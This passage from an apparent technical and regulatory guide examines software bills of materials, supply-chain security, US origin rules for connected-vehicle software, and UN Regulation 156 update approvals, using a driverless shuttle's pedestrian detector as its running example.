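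The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, does require an SBOM by name. The list must be machine-readable and cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", as quoted in *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, a reference entry on the Act. For the shuttle's library, that minimum would cover only the first row of the table above. The main obligations begin on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

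But the Act excludes products covered by Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the vehicle safety regulation that makes Regulation 155 compulsory in the EU, because the vehicle rules already contain cybersecurity requirements, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex. Avoiding two sets of audits on that ground is reasonable, but as a result the EU requires an SBOM for a connected doorbell and not for a driverless shuttle. Automotive IQ's *Article 2(2)(c) Exempts Your Vehicle From the EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that much of the industry had still treated the September reporting deadlines as an addition to Regulation 155.

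The exclusion has limits. According to Mondaq's *Exclusions and Transitional Scope Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, it applies to systems delivered inside approved vehicles, while the same systems remain within the Act if a company sells them separately outside the approval regime. A draft act from the European Commission would also leave some two- and three-wheeled vehicles under the Act. For the shuttle, the position is roughly this:

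- **The detector** is excluded as part of the shuttle. If its supplier also sells it to makers of security cameras, that version needs an SBOM, and the shuttle's manufacturer could ask for a copy. Whether the sale to the shuttle's manufacturer is itself covered is less clear, because the vehicle regulation also applies to components intended for vehicles.
- **The inference library** is outside the Act if its maintainers don't supply it commercially. The Act normally makes the company that builds such a library into its product responsible for checking it, but here that company makes an excluded vehicle.
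- **The route service** would count only as part of a product whose manufacturer designed the service or took responsibility for it. An independent route company doesn't meet that condition, and if the shuttle's manufacturer ran the service, the product would be the excluded shuttle.
- **A tracking device** that the operator buys and fits later is probably covered.

The Act therefore does not require anyone to list the shuttle's inference library. The manufacturer must still manage the library's risks under Regulation 155, but it can choose how to keep its records.

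### What an ordinary SBOM omits about AI

The usual definitions of an SBOM mainly cover code, and model weights are data. CISA's document allows an SBOM to exclude files that aren't code, and the Cyber Resilience Act defines software as "computer code". A manufacturer could arguably satisfy both without listing the detector's weights, even though those weights largely determine whether the shuttle recognises a pedestrian.

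Even if the SBOM includes the weights, it may contain little information about them. If the supplier retrains the detector on images labelled by a new firm, for example, the code and inference library stay the same, and the SBOM shows only a new hash and perhaps a new version number. The manufacturer can tell that the weights changed, but not that a different firm decided which objects in the training images to label as pedestrians.

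The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for AI in May to supplement an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM). Its 50 elements fall into seven groups: the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The list is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help companies comply with parts of the EU AI Act. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the list to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

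Most SBOMs use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. CycloneDX added fields for machine learning in version 1.5, and SPDX added AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0. The table shows where each format would record the information that an ordinary SBOM omits.

| Missing item | G7 element | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model hash value | Component of type `machine-learning-model`, with `hashes` | `AIPackage`, with a hash |
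| Training method | Model training properties | `approach` | `informationAboutTraining`, `hyperparameter` |
| Training data | Dataset hash and provenance | `datasets`, pointing to a `data` component | `DatasetPackage`, linked by `trainedOn` |
| Pretrained base model | Model description | `pedigree`, under `ancestors` | `descendantOf` |
| Labelling | Dataset provenance | No dedicated field | No dedicated field; `dataPreprocessing` is the closest |
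| Conversion for the vehicle's processor | No dedicated element | `formulation` | Build profile |
| Hosted services | System data flow | `services` | No dedicated class |

Suppliers often build a detector by adapting a base model, a network that someone else trained on general images. A backdoor in the base model may survive the adaptation. If the SBOM names the base model, a manufacturer that learns of a problem in it can find every detector built from it.

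CycloneDX puts most of its other AI information in a "model card". The card describes the network's task, architecture, inputs and outputs. It also holds performance figures, each of which can have a confidence interval and a `slice`, the subset of data behind the figure. The shuttle's supplier could use slices to report separate detection rates for wheelchair users and for people at night. The card can also list intended users and uses, technical limitations, performance trade-offs, and ethical, fairness and environmental considerations.

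The AI profile in SPDX has fields for a model's type, domain, limitations, performance metrics, explainability, energy consumption, standards compliance, use of sensitive personal data and safety risk assessment. Its `metricDecisionThreshold` field could record the confidence threshold at which the shuttle brakes for a pedestrian. For datasets, SPDX covers the size, type, collection method, intended use, known biases, noise, confidentiality, anonymisation, availability, update method and the sensors that gathered the data. The sensor entry might show that every training image came from a camera mounted higher than the shuttle's.

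The G7 list is weaker on performance. Its examples of operational measures include uptime and latency, but not detection accuracy. It also has no element for how much autonomy a system has, although SPDX has a field for this. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including one but left it out, noting that safety rules might deal with autonomy.

The most serious omission for a vehicle is conversion, because the converter's settings can change a network's decisions, as *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* showed. The G7 list has places for the converted file's hash and for the software that runs the file, but none specifically for the converter's settings. The shuttle's manufacturer should record the converter's version, the number format and the sample it used, even if the minimum elements don't require them.

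Hosted services raise the question of how often to update the record. The route company may change its software several times a day, and CISA's document says that an SBOM for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. It suggests providing snapshots through an automated interface. A practical minimum for the shuttle would be to log the route service's version with each trip, so that investigators can later determine which software directed the shuttle onto a particular road.

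### What scans of driving software have found

Haque and colleagues examined three open-source projects: Apollo; Autoware, a complete driving system popular with researchers; and openpilot, which provides driver assistance. They checked the dependencies with Semgrep, which scans both code and dependencies. Separately, they used Microsoft's SBOM generator to list each project's components and Grype to look those components up in vulnerability databases.

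| Project | Dependencies Semgrep scanned | Semgrep's findings | Microsoft and Grype's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1,515 | 91 | 84 |
| openpilot | 314 | 1 | 3 |
| Autoware Core | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Semgrep scanned no dependencies for Autoware, whose result looks the best. Autoware certainly has some, because it runs on ROS 2, a large collection of robotics software. Haque and colleagues suggest that the result may reflect a smaller codebase or up-to-date dependencies, but more likely the scanner didn't recognise the way Autoware declares its dependencies. A manufacturer that received such a report about its inference library could easily mistake a failed scan for a clean one.

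For Apollo, Microsoft's generator listed 1,532 components, about 5% of which had known vulnerabilities. The two methods produced roughly the same total number of findings, but Semgrep reported 15 critical ones and Grype reported 10. Haque and colleagues had no hand-checked list to compare the results with, so the experiment doesn't show which method was more accurate.

The names of the flagged packages are another reason to interpret the scan results cautiously. The critical findings in Apollo included ejs and loader-utils, JavaScript packages for building web pages, which probably have more to do with a browser display than with steering. The flagged packages in openpilot included two for Ruby, although its developers write mainly in C++ and Python. Scanners work best with languages whose projects keep a standard list of dependencies. C++ projects often don't keep one, so scanners may miss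 dependencies in the parts of driving software that must run fast, which are usually written in C++.

Haque and colleagues also searched the projects' own code for weaknesses, but their figures are not counts of confirmed defects and varied widely by tool. Flawfinder and Bandit, which check C++ and Python respectively, together reported 1,489 weaknesses in openpilot and 725 in Apollo, while Semgrep reported 57 and 71. Most of openpilot's total came from a category for poor handling of unexpected conditions, in which Bandit includes ordinary assertion statements, so many of those findings are probably harmless. The paper also lists 1,179 vulnerable Python files in openpilot out of 481 analysed, which must be a count of warnings, not files.

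*Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems (2025)* examined successive versions of Apollo, Autoware and the simulator AirSim. The researchers ran 37 kinds of query and found 12 types of vulnerability, with more vulnerabilities in complex perception modules. Third-party libraries often introduced vulnerabilities during the build. Autoware versions 23.08 and 23.10 each had eight C++ warnings and one Python error. In version 1.0, the vulnerabilities in the build folder disappeared because the libraries' developers had fixed them. A manufacturer that never updates its inference library would not receive such fixes.

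### Tampered packages and models

Attackers introduce some vulnerabilities deliberately. Haque and colleagues cite work by Ladisa and others, who catalogued 107 ways to attack a software supply chain and linked them to 94 real incidents. The methods include publishing a malicious package under a name close to a popular one and taking over a maintainer's account. Haque and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Guo and others, who identified 4,669 malicious package files in PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. About 75% of the flagged packages had reached users' projects, and many stole passwords or ran commands. For a vehicle manufacturer, the immediate danger is to its developers' computers and build servers, from which an intruder could alter software before it is signed.

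An SBOM helps more after a supply-chain attack is discovered than before. In 2024, a developer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. A contributor had done useful work for about two years and gained the maintainer's trust before inserting the backdoor into two official releases. An SBOM would have listed those releases with the correct hashes, but it would not have revealed the backdoor. Once the attack became public, companies with good SBOMs could search them for the two version numbers instead of inspecting every machine.

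Model files carry a similar risk. Some formats can contain code that runs as soon as a program opens the file. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. Formats that store only numbers avoid this attack, and the shuttle's manufacturer could require one.

A hash can confirm that the supplier's weights file arrived unaltered, but not that the weights or the base model they came from are free of backdoors. Vulnerability databases are also less useful for model weights, because they mainly describe flaws in named versions of software.

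### False alarms, trade secrets and unpaid maintainers

Without an SBOM, the shuttle's manufacturer would have to investigate every newly published flaw from scratch. Engineers often object that SBOMs produce more warnings than anyone can handle, and false alarms are a good reason to sort warnings by their consequences. Apollo's 91 findings would occupy a small team for some time, and a few may concern code that never runs in a vehicle. Semgrep reduces the work by separating dependencies that the software uses from those it doesn't. VEX documents can reduce it further, as CISA points out, if they come from a trusted source. A supplier that writes "not affected" saves itself the cost of a repair, so the manufacturer should check the supplier's reasons for anything that could affect braking or steering.

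Suppliers worry about trade secrets, because a list of components may show competitors how a product works and a list of training datasets may reveal years of expensive collection. The Cyber Resilience Act partly accommodates this concern. *Software bill of materials (SBOM)* explains that manufacturers need not publish the list of components but must give it to authorities on a reasoned request. Manufacturers can also decide whether to share it with users, according to Springlex's (2024) copy of the Act's annex. CISA allows an SBOM's author to mark details as withheld, though a customer may then treat the document as incomplete.

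Hashes offer a partial compromise for training data. If the detector's supplier records a dataset's hash at the time of training, an auditor can later confirm that the supplier is showing the same dataset, without the manufacturer receiving a copy. The case for secrecy is weaker for ordinary libraries, because a capable attacker can often identify them by examining the finished program, so withholding the list mostly inconveniences the customer.

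The maintainers of the inference library owe the manufacturer nothing and may ignore a bug report or abandon the project. The Cyber Resilience Act leaves responsibility with the company that profits from the component. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence on open-source components, for example by checking their history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases or running additional tests. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainers, fix its own product and share any fix it has written with them. The Act also allows for voluntary security attestation programmes, which manufacturers that use the software, among others, could start or fund.

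The shuttle's manufacturer is exempt from these duties but would be sensible to adopt them. It should keep a complete copy of the library's source code and the tools to build it, and employ or contract someone who can repair the code. This will cost more than downloading the next free version. If the manufacturer can't afford it, it should choose a library with paid support, because it will be responsible for the shuttle's security long after the volunteers stop maintaining the library.

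## Checking the national origin of software and hardware

An inventory lists which company supplied each part of the shuttle's software, but not who controls that company. In the United States the manufacturer has to find out who does, because a Commerce Department rule restricts driving software and wireless equipment with certain links to China or Russia. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rule, which is separate from NHTSA's safety standards.

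### What the rule covers

The rule in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) applies to road vehicles that communicate wirelessly and weigh no more than 4,536 kilograms (10,000 pounds) when fully loaded. It covers a 3.5-tonne shuttle but not a five-tonne shuttle with identical software. BIS said in January 2025 that it intended to propose a separate rule for commercial vehicles such as buses.

The rule covers the vehicle connectivity system and the software of the ADS. The connectivity system is the hardware and software that directly enable radio communication above 450 megahertz, including cellular, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite links. The rule therefore covers a Chinese cellular modem but not a Chinese lidar sensor. In the preamble to the final rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that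 lidar poses a national security risk, but it chose to concentrate on the equipment that sends sensor data out of the vehicle.

"Covered software" means software that runs on the main processors of either system and in which anyone outside the United States has an interest. There are three exclusions:

- firmware, the software that directly controls a particular hardware device
- open-source software, unless someone has modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the result
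- components from before 17 March 2026, provided that no entity with a Chinese or Russian link maintains or alters them after that date.

The shuttle's inference library is open source, so its contributors' nationality doesn't matter as long as the manufacturer uses the published version. If the manufacturer adapts the library privately, it loses the exclusion for open-source software and has to trace who wrote the code.

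It is less certain whether the rule covers the detector's weights. The definition mentions application, middleware and system software, but not trained weights or training data. Yet according to the preamble, a company buying an ADS probably doesn't know all the data used to train it, which leaves the system open to poisoned data. A careful manufacturer would trace the origin of the weights as if the rule named them.

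The route service is probably outside the definition because its software runs on a server rather than in the vehicle. So a Chinese company could apparently choose the shuttle's route, even though the rule will eventually bar the manufacturer from importing a Chinese modem to receive it. BIS had proposed that importers list the external endpoints their hardware connects to, but the final rule doesn't require this.

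### What counts as a link, and from when

A supplier can have a Chinese or Russian link without an address in either country. The rule applies to:

- companies with their headquarters, main place of business or incorporation in China or Russia
- citizens or residents of either country who are not US citizens or permanent residents
- anyone acting under the direction of either government, or of a person whose activities it controls or mainly finances
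- companies anywhere that such people or companies have the power to control, even if they never use it.

Control of a supplier can come from a majority of the votes, a dominant minority, board seats, a special share or a contract. No fixed percentage of ownership defines control, so looking up each supplier's largest shareholder isn't enough. But an employee's citizenship alone doesn't create a link, so a German supplier may employ a Chinese engineer.

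Violations must be "knowing", which includes deliberately avoiding the facts. The ban is wider for manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control, which cannot sell new vehicles containing connectivity hardware or covered software, wherever those came from, or use vehicles with an ADS to offer commercial services such as robotaxis.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 17 March 2025 | The rule takes effect |
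| 17 March 2026 | Cut-off for the exclusion of older software |
| Model year 2027 | Bans begin on linked software and on sales by linked manufacturers |
| 1 January 2029 | Ban begins on importing linked connectivity hardware that has no model year |
| Model year 2030 | Ban begins on importing other linked connectivity hardware |

A model year can begin before the calendar year of the same number. Replacement hardware for vehicles from before model year 2030 remains exempt.

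### Declarations and permissions

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the manufacturer to file a declaration of conformity whenever the covered software involves any foreign interest. A detector from a German supplier would require a declaration even though the rule allows its use. The manufacturer must file at least 60 days before it first imports or sells vehicles from each model year. In later years, it can confirm the earlier declaration if nothing material has changed.

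The declaration identifies the vehicles and certifies that their covered software has no prohibited link. BIS first proposed that companies submit a full bill of materials, but many objected to sharing proprietary information. Companies may now keep the evidence and produce it on request. The evidence must identify the author, timestamp, component and supplier of every proprietary addition to the software, and the manufacturer must keep its records for ten years. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

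The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also considered an easier route for companies that make fewer than 1,000 vehicles, which might have suited the shuttle's manufacturer. BIS's *Small Entity Compliance Guide for the Connected Vehicles Final Rule* (2025) confirms that the rule has no exception for small businesses.

A company can apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a specific authorisation to do something the rule prohibits. BIS normally decides within 90 days and doesn't publish its decisions. It also issues general authorisations, which anyone who meets the conditions can use. BIS's *General Authorization No. 1 (Amended)* (2026), dated 18 June, allows imported test vehicles to contain prohibited software if they spend fewer than 30 days on public roads in any twelve months.

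On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Authorization No. 3* (2026) created a registry of approved suppliers. Suppliers can apply to join it themselves, whereas under Regulation 155 only the vehicle manufacturer can seek approval. BIS may impose conditions and can remove a supplier at any time on national security grounds, so Hogan Lovells' *US OICTS creates approved supplier list for connected vehicle supply chains* advises manufacturers to keep checking listed suppliers.

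### A detector with a Chinese-owned author

Suppose a US company builds the shuttle for model year 2027. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore wrote the pedestrian detector in 2023. In February 2026, a company in Michigan bought the code, the weights and all the rights to them, and has maintained the detector since.

The Singapore firm's ownership would normally prohibit the detector, so the manufacturer must rely on the exclusion for older software. Venable's *BIS Connected Vehicle Rule Requires Vehicle Software to be Disconnected from China* (2026) advises that any transfer of code or rights had to be complete by 17 March 2026. Manufacturers should also be able to show that nobody with a prohibited link can still change the software.

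The manufacturer would therefore want the sale contract, a dated copy of the code and weights from the cut-off, and proof that the Singapore firm's accounts no longer work. It would need a log of every later change, with each author's employer. It should also find out who controls the Michigan company, and whether the Singapore firm kept any shares or contractual rights that amount to control.

If the evidence is sound, the detector passes. Several later events could alter that for new shuttles:

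| Later event | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The Michigan company fixes a bug | Still passes |
| The Singapore firm writes a patch as a favour | Fails, because a linked entity has altered the software |
| A Chinese investor takes control of the Michigan company | Fails once the company updates the detector, and probably if it supplies further copies |
| A firm in China labels images for retraining | Unclear, because the firm influences the weights without touching the code |
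| A Canadian distributor delivers the old version | Unclear, because of BIS's own guidance |

The Canadian case is uncertain because of an answer in BIS's FAQs. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*, software written before the cut-off still counts as covered if a "foreign person" supplies it afterwards. Taken literally, "foreign person" includes a Canadian. The detector would then be covered software designed by a Chinese-owned firm, so the ban would apply. BIS may have meant only Chinese and Russian suppliers. The manufacturer can request an advisory opinion, which BIS aims to give within 60 days.

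The software bans apply to importing vehicles and selling new ones, so on their wording alone they don't seem to cover sending the Singapore firm's patch to a shuttle already in service. A software update doesn't by itself require a new declaration. But if the manufacturer discovers an error that could mislead BIS about the software's source, it must correct its declaration within 60 days. If the vehicles no longer qualify, it has 30 days to stop the prohibited conduct and apply for a specific authorisation. With only an annual check, the manufacturer could sell dozens of shuttles containing the patch before discovering the problem, so it should check the software's origin before every release.

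### The government's reasons and industry's objections

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is concerned that a foreign government could extract data from vehicles or control them remotely. It argues that China and Russia can legally compel companies to cooperate with their intelligence services, so even a supplier with no hostile intentions could become a threat. An automated driving system (ADS) is an attractive target because it can send commands to almost every part of a vehicle. In one of the agency's examples, an altered update opens a door while the vehicle is moving.

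One commenter on the proposal called these threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies had good reason to avoid provoking a conflict. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that many of the risks are forward-looking, but replied that the strategic benefit of an attack might outweigh the harm to the attacker. The case for acting early is reasonable, since testing can't reliably find a hidden trigger in a neural network. It would be more convincing if the rule also covered the servers that send instructions to vehicles.

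BIS received 101 comments on its proposal. Many commenters supported its assessment of the risk but objected to the rule's breadth, paperwork and timetable. The Consumer Technology Association argued that one year might be too short for some companies to replace their software, and four years too short for some hardware importers.

The rule can affect even cars whose software is developed in the United States. *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article based on Reuters reporting, explains that Ford develops the Lincoln Nautilus's software in the United States but installs it in China, so it has had to request authorisation to keep importing the car. Ford will probably need an answer by January 2027, when it is likely to start importing the 2027 model. The Global Times is Chinese state media and has an interest in presenting the rule as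 costly, but the facts about the Nautilus come from Ford.

### Congress may go further

The Connected Vehicle Security Act would put wider restrictions into law. A Senate committee approved a version on 22 July 2026 (Roll Call, *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that the bill needed substantial revision (Li, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, 2026). In early December, the bill's sponsors in both chambers announced an agreement in principle. Their stated reasons include national security and protecting American car workers from subsidised competition (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026).

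EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) describes the latest House text, which would add Iran and North Korea to the countries covered and, from 1 January 2027, ban vehicles designed or manufactured mainly in any of the four. The software ban would still begin with model year 2027, but the hardware ban would start on 1 January 2030. Civil penalties would be the greater of $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction. The restrictions would expire after 15 years unless the Commerce Secretary extended them.

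The Congressional Budget Office found that the Senate version would impose requirements on private companies, but could not determine what they would cost. The House may vote in the week of 7 December. According to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*, a bill must win a two-thirds majority under the expedited procedure. The Senate would then need to pass the bill and the president would need to sign it, so for now the shuttle's manufacturer has to follow only the existing rule.

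*US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) reports that the bill's thresholds for Chinese ownership could also affect carmakers based outside China. Chinese ownership already causes difficulty for such carmakers. InsideEVs has reported that the US let Volvo keep selling cars but refused Polestar, although the Chinese group Geely has a controlling interest in Volvo and close ties to Polestar. BIS keeps its decisions confidential, so other manufacturers can learn little from the different outcomes.

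### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's nearest equivalent is a new Cybersecurity Act, which the European Commission proposed in January 2026. It would let the EU identify countries of concern and restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors. Unlike the US rule, which already names the countries and the vehicle systems, the proposal would create a procedure for deciding on restrictions later. It will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

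Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 is in force and lets ministers restrict equipment from a named supplier. However, it applies to public telecoms networks and services, not to the software in a shuttle.

*China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports that China is introducing a national standard that will require new vehicles with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. The standard covers what vehicles can do rather than who made them. It may make Chinese cars harder to sell in the United States, where officials regard remote access as one of the main dangers.

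### Origin and road safety

An origin check is a poor way to judge whether a vehicle drives safely. Baidu is Chinese, but the US rule would not cover the open-source code of its Apollo software if a manufacturer used it unmodified, even though scans have found vulnerable dependencies in that code. A detector written entirely in Michigan could also pass the check and still fail to detect people in wheelchairs.

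A sound component can also fail the origin check. The ban would apply to the Singapore firm's detector even if it were the most accurate on the market, and the manufacturer might have to replace it with one that had been used far less on the road. BIS can consider security measures when it decides on an authorisation, but its approval doesn't exempt a vehicle from any safety law.

The two aims conflict most directly when a detector needs an urgent repair. The engineers in Singapore may understand its faults better than anyone, but if they write the patch, the manufacturer can't sell new shuttles containing it without permission. Waiting 90 days for BIS would be unacceptable if the fault made the detector miss pedestrians. The Michigan company therefore needs engineers who can repair the detector without help from Singapore, and the manufacturer should test whether they can before it relies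 on the exclusion for older software.

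## Deciding whether a software update needs approval

When the supplier delivers a new version of the detector, the shuttle's manufacturer must determine whether its existing approvals cover it. Under UN Regulation 156, the manufacturer uses a software update management system (SUMS) to identify which updates affect an approval, and the approval authority audits that system rather than examining every update. In the UK, the Vehicle Certification Agency does this by reviewing the manufacturer's documents and interviewing the people involved.

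In the EU, the regulation has applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose manufacturers change approved characteristics after registration, and since July 2024 to all new types. Since 7 July 2026 it has also applied to new vehicles of existing types whose manufacturers make such changes. Vehicles that several companies build in stages do not have to comply until July 2029.

The regulation defines software and software updates broadly. Software is the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction", according to the copy of the official text hosted by Glama, a software directory. The detector's weights are digital data, so they count as software here even though an ordinary SBOM may leave them out. A software update is "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", which can be as small as a change to the shuttle's braking threshold.

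### Which vehicles, and in what condition

Paragraph 7.1.1 sets out the processes the manufacturer must have, beginning with record-keeping. Under 7.1.1.2, the manufacturer must be able to identify every initial and updated software version in an approved system, together with the relevant hardware. The records include integrity validation data, such as hashes. For the detector, a useful entry would give the version and hash of the weights, the version of the inference library and the model of the processor.

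Next, under 7.1.1.5, the manufacturer identifies how the updated system depends on others. The detector sends positions and confidence scores to the planning software. If a retrained detector gives slightly higher scores to everything, more shadows and litter bins will exceed the threshold of 0.5, and the shuttle will brake for them even though the planning software has not changed.

The manufacturer then selects the target vehicles (7.1.1.6) and confirms that the update is compatible with them before issuing it (7.1.1.7). The check uses each vehicle's last known configuration. Suppose that, in a fleet of 40 shuttles, 36 have the current inference library, three missed the last update because they were in a workshop, and one has had its processor replaced with a newer model. The manufacturer can clear the 36 together but has to examine the other four separately, because the same weights can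 produce different decisions with a different library or processor. The last known configuration may also be out of date, for example if a garage has just replaced a camera.

### Assessing the effect on approvals

Regulation 156 requires separate assessments of approved systems, of functions, and of anything else the vehicle needs for safe operation.

Paragraph 7.1.1.8 requires the manufacturer to record whether the update affects any approved systems, and whether it could change a parameter that defines such a system or that the authority relied on in approving it. One example is the highest speed at which the shuttle may drive itself.

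Paragraph 7.1.1.9 deals with functions that the update would add, alter or enable. "Enable" matters because manufacturers often install software before they switch it on. A shuttle could leave the factory with a dormant reversing function, and an engineer could activate it a year later by changing one setting. The manufacturer must consider whether:

- entries in the information package, the file it gave the authority, will need changing
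- test results "no longer cover the vehicle after modification"
- any change to the vehicle's functions will affect its approval.

The test results are the hardest of these to judge, partly because a test report may not identify the software on the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025) summarises a proposal to include that information in test reports under UN regulations. Without that information, a manufacturer would have to work out from its own records which version the technical service tested.

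Paragraph 7.1.1.10 covers systems that no approval mentions but that the vehicle needs in order to operate safely. The fan that cools the shuttle's main computer could be one. If an update to the fan's controller lets the computer overheat, the shuttle can no longer drive. This paragraph also uses the vehicle's functions at registration as the baseline, whereas 7.1.1.9 uses those at approval. The two dates may be years apart, with several updates in between.

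For every update, including those that need no approval, paragraph 7.1.2.5 requires the manufacturer to document:

- its purpose, and the systems or functions it may affect
- which of those have type approval
- whether it affects their compliance with the relevant requirements, or any approval parameter
- whether the manufacturer sought an approval
- how and under what conditions the vehicle can install it
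- confirmation that installation will be safe and secure, and that the update has passed verification and validation.

The list doesn't expressly include the reasons for each answer. A sensible manufacturer would add them, because an auditor who later finds only "no effect on approved systems" will have little to check.

### What the RXSWIN identifies

The vehicle manufacturer defines the RXSWIN, which identifies approval-relevant software and isn't the version number of a single program. R79SWIN, for example, could cover software in the steering controller, a camera and the main driving computer. The manufacturer keeps an auditable register of the software versions and hashes covered by each identifier before and after every update.

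An inspector can read the identifier through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port. If the manufacturer doesn't store identifiers on the vehicle, it must declare the relevant software versions to the authority and make those versions readable through the port.

Under paragraph 7.2.1.2.1, the manufacturer is required to change the RXSWIN only when a modification of the relevant software leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. Two shuttles can therefore show the same identifier while running different software, if the manufacturer decided that the difference didn't affect the approval. An inspector who reads only the identifier can't tell whether that decision was wrong. The register would show the difference, but it is unclear who may consult it. Japan has asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval should have access, according to GlobalAutoRegs'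 *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. The answer matters to any country that accepts another country's approvals and has the vehicles on its roads.

### Who decides, and who checks

The manufacturer makes the initial judgement. If it concludes that an update does not affect any approval, it completes its records and installs the update without telling the authority.

If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer normally deals with the authority under the regulation for the affected system, such as steering or braking. The separate approval under Regulation 156 covers how the vehicle receives updates. A new method of checking signatures might affect that approval, but a new detector would not.

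Once the manufacturer notifies the authority of a modification, the authority can accept it or require a further test report, as under Regulation 155. An extension keeps the original approval and adds a numbered entry that describes the change. The manufacturer needs a new approval when the modified vehicle no longer belongs to the approved type.

The definition of a vehicle type depends on the regulation. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers assistance systems that a driver supervises, groups vehicles by the "system characteristics and design" and by features that significantly influence the system's performance. A correction to the lane-change software would probably keep a vehicle within its type, but replacing the whole system with one of a different design probably wouldn't. Many changes fall between those cases, and the authority makes the final decision.

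Paragraph 9.1.3 requires the authority or its technical service to check the manufacturer's decisions periodically, "particularly" where the manufacturer chose not to notify an update. They may check a sample. A manufacturer that released an update every two weeks would make 78 decisions during a three-year SUMS certificate, so auditors who sampled ten would check about one in eight. The authority can withdraw the certificate or the approval if it finds that the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements.

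This arrangement saves the authority from reading thousands of files about trivial changes, such as corrected spelling on a screen. But the manufacturer saves time and money whenever it answers "no effect", and an auditor may not review that answer until the update has been on the road for a year. The risk of a wrong answer is greater for neural networks, because even an honest engineer can misjudge what a change affects.

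### Three updates to the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle has an approval under EU rules for its automated driving, as well as approvals for braking, steering, cyber security and software updates.

The screen inside the shuttle cuts off the last letters of "Hospital, main entrance", and an engineer corrects the layout. The display has its own processor and sends nothing to the driving software, so the manufacturer finds no dependency that matters. The update doesn't alter an approved system, a parameter or any function relevant to safety. The manufacturer records this and installs the fix.

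The answer could change if the same screen shows warning symbols. UN Regulation 121 covers the identification of controls, warning lights and indicators, and a new layout might shrink or move a symbol. The engineer should check everything the screen can show, including messages that appear only in an emergency.

**A retrained detector**

The supplier has retrained the pedestrian detector because it missed too many people in wheelchairs. The retraining changed the network's weights but not its structure, inputs or outputs.

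The manufacturer could argue that the update needs no approval step because it changes no function or parameter. The shuttle still detects pedestrians and brakes for them, as described in the information package, and the new detector scores better in the manufacturer's own tests.

The difficulty is paragraph 7.1.1.9(b), because the authority tested a shuttle with the old weights. Retraining can make a network worse at something it used to do well, so those test results don't show how the new version behaves. The manufacturer's own tests may show that the new version is safe, but they are new evidence that the authority hasn't seen. The better decision is to notify the authority and expect an extension of the approval.

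If the supplier retrains the detector every week, this would be slow and expensive. The manufacturer could collect the improvements and release them a few times a year. Waiting is harder to defend when the new version repairs a dangerous fault, and Regulation 156 contains no separate procedure for urgent updates.

If the authority decides that the existing approval is enough and grants no extension, the RXSWIN can stay the same. Shuttles with the old and new detectors would then have the same identifier, although one version detects wheelchair users better than the other.

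**A higher speed limit.** The operator wants to raise the shuttle's speed limit from 30 to 45 kilometres an hour. An engineer can do this by changing one number, so it is the smallest of the three updates by data size.

Raising the shuttle's speed from 30 to 45 kilometres an hour has the largest effect on the approval. If the shuttle brakes at 3 metres per second squared, its stopping distance grows from about 11.6 metres to 26 metres, not counting the distance it travels while reacting. The detector must therefore recognise pedestrians much further away than it did in the approval tests. The speed is part of the operational design domain (ODD), so changing it makes the information package wrong. The manufacturer needs at least an extension of the approval, with new tests, and the authority may decide that the faster shuttle is a new type.

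Reducing the limit to 20 kilometres an hour is also a software update, and the manufacturer must assess and record it. But the shuttle would stay within its approved range of speeds, so the existing tests would probably still cover it. If a fault appears in the detector, the manufacturer can therefore slow the fleet while the authority considers the repair.

| | Display fix | Retrained detector | Higher speed limit |
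|---|---|---|---|
| Affects an approved system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changes an approval parameter | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Existing test results still apply | Yes | Not safely | No |
| Decision | Record and install | Notify, and expect an extension | Apply for an extension or a new approval |
| RXSWIN | Unchanged | Changes if the authority grants an extension | Changes |

### The 01 series of amendments

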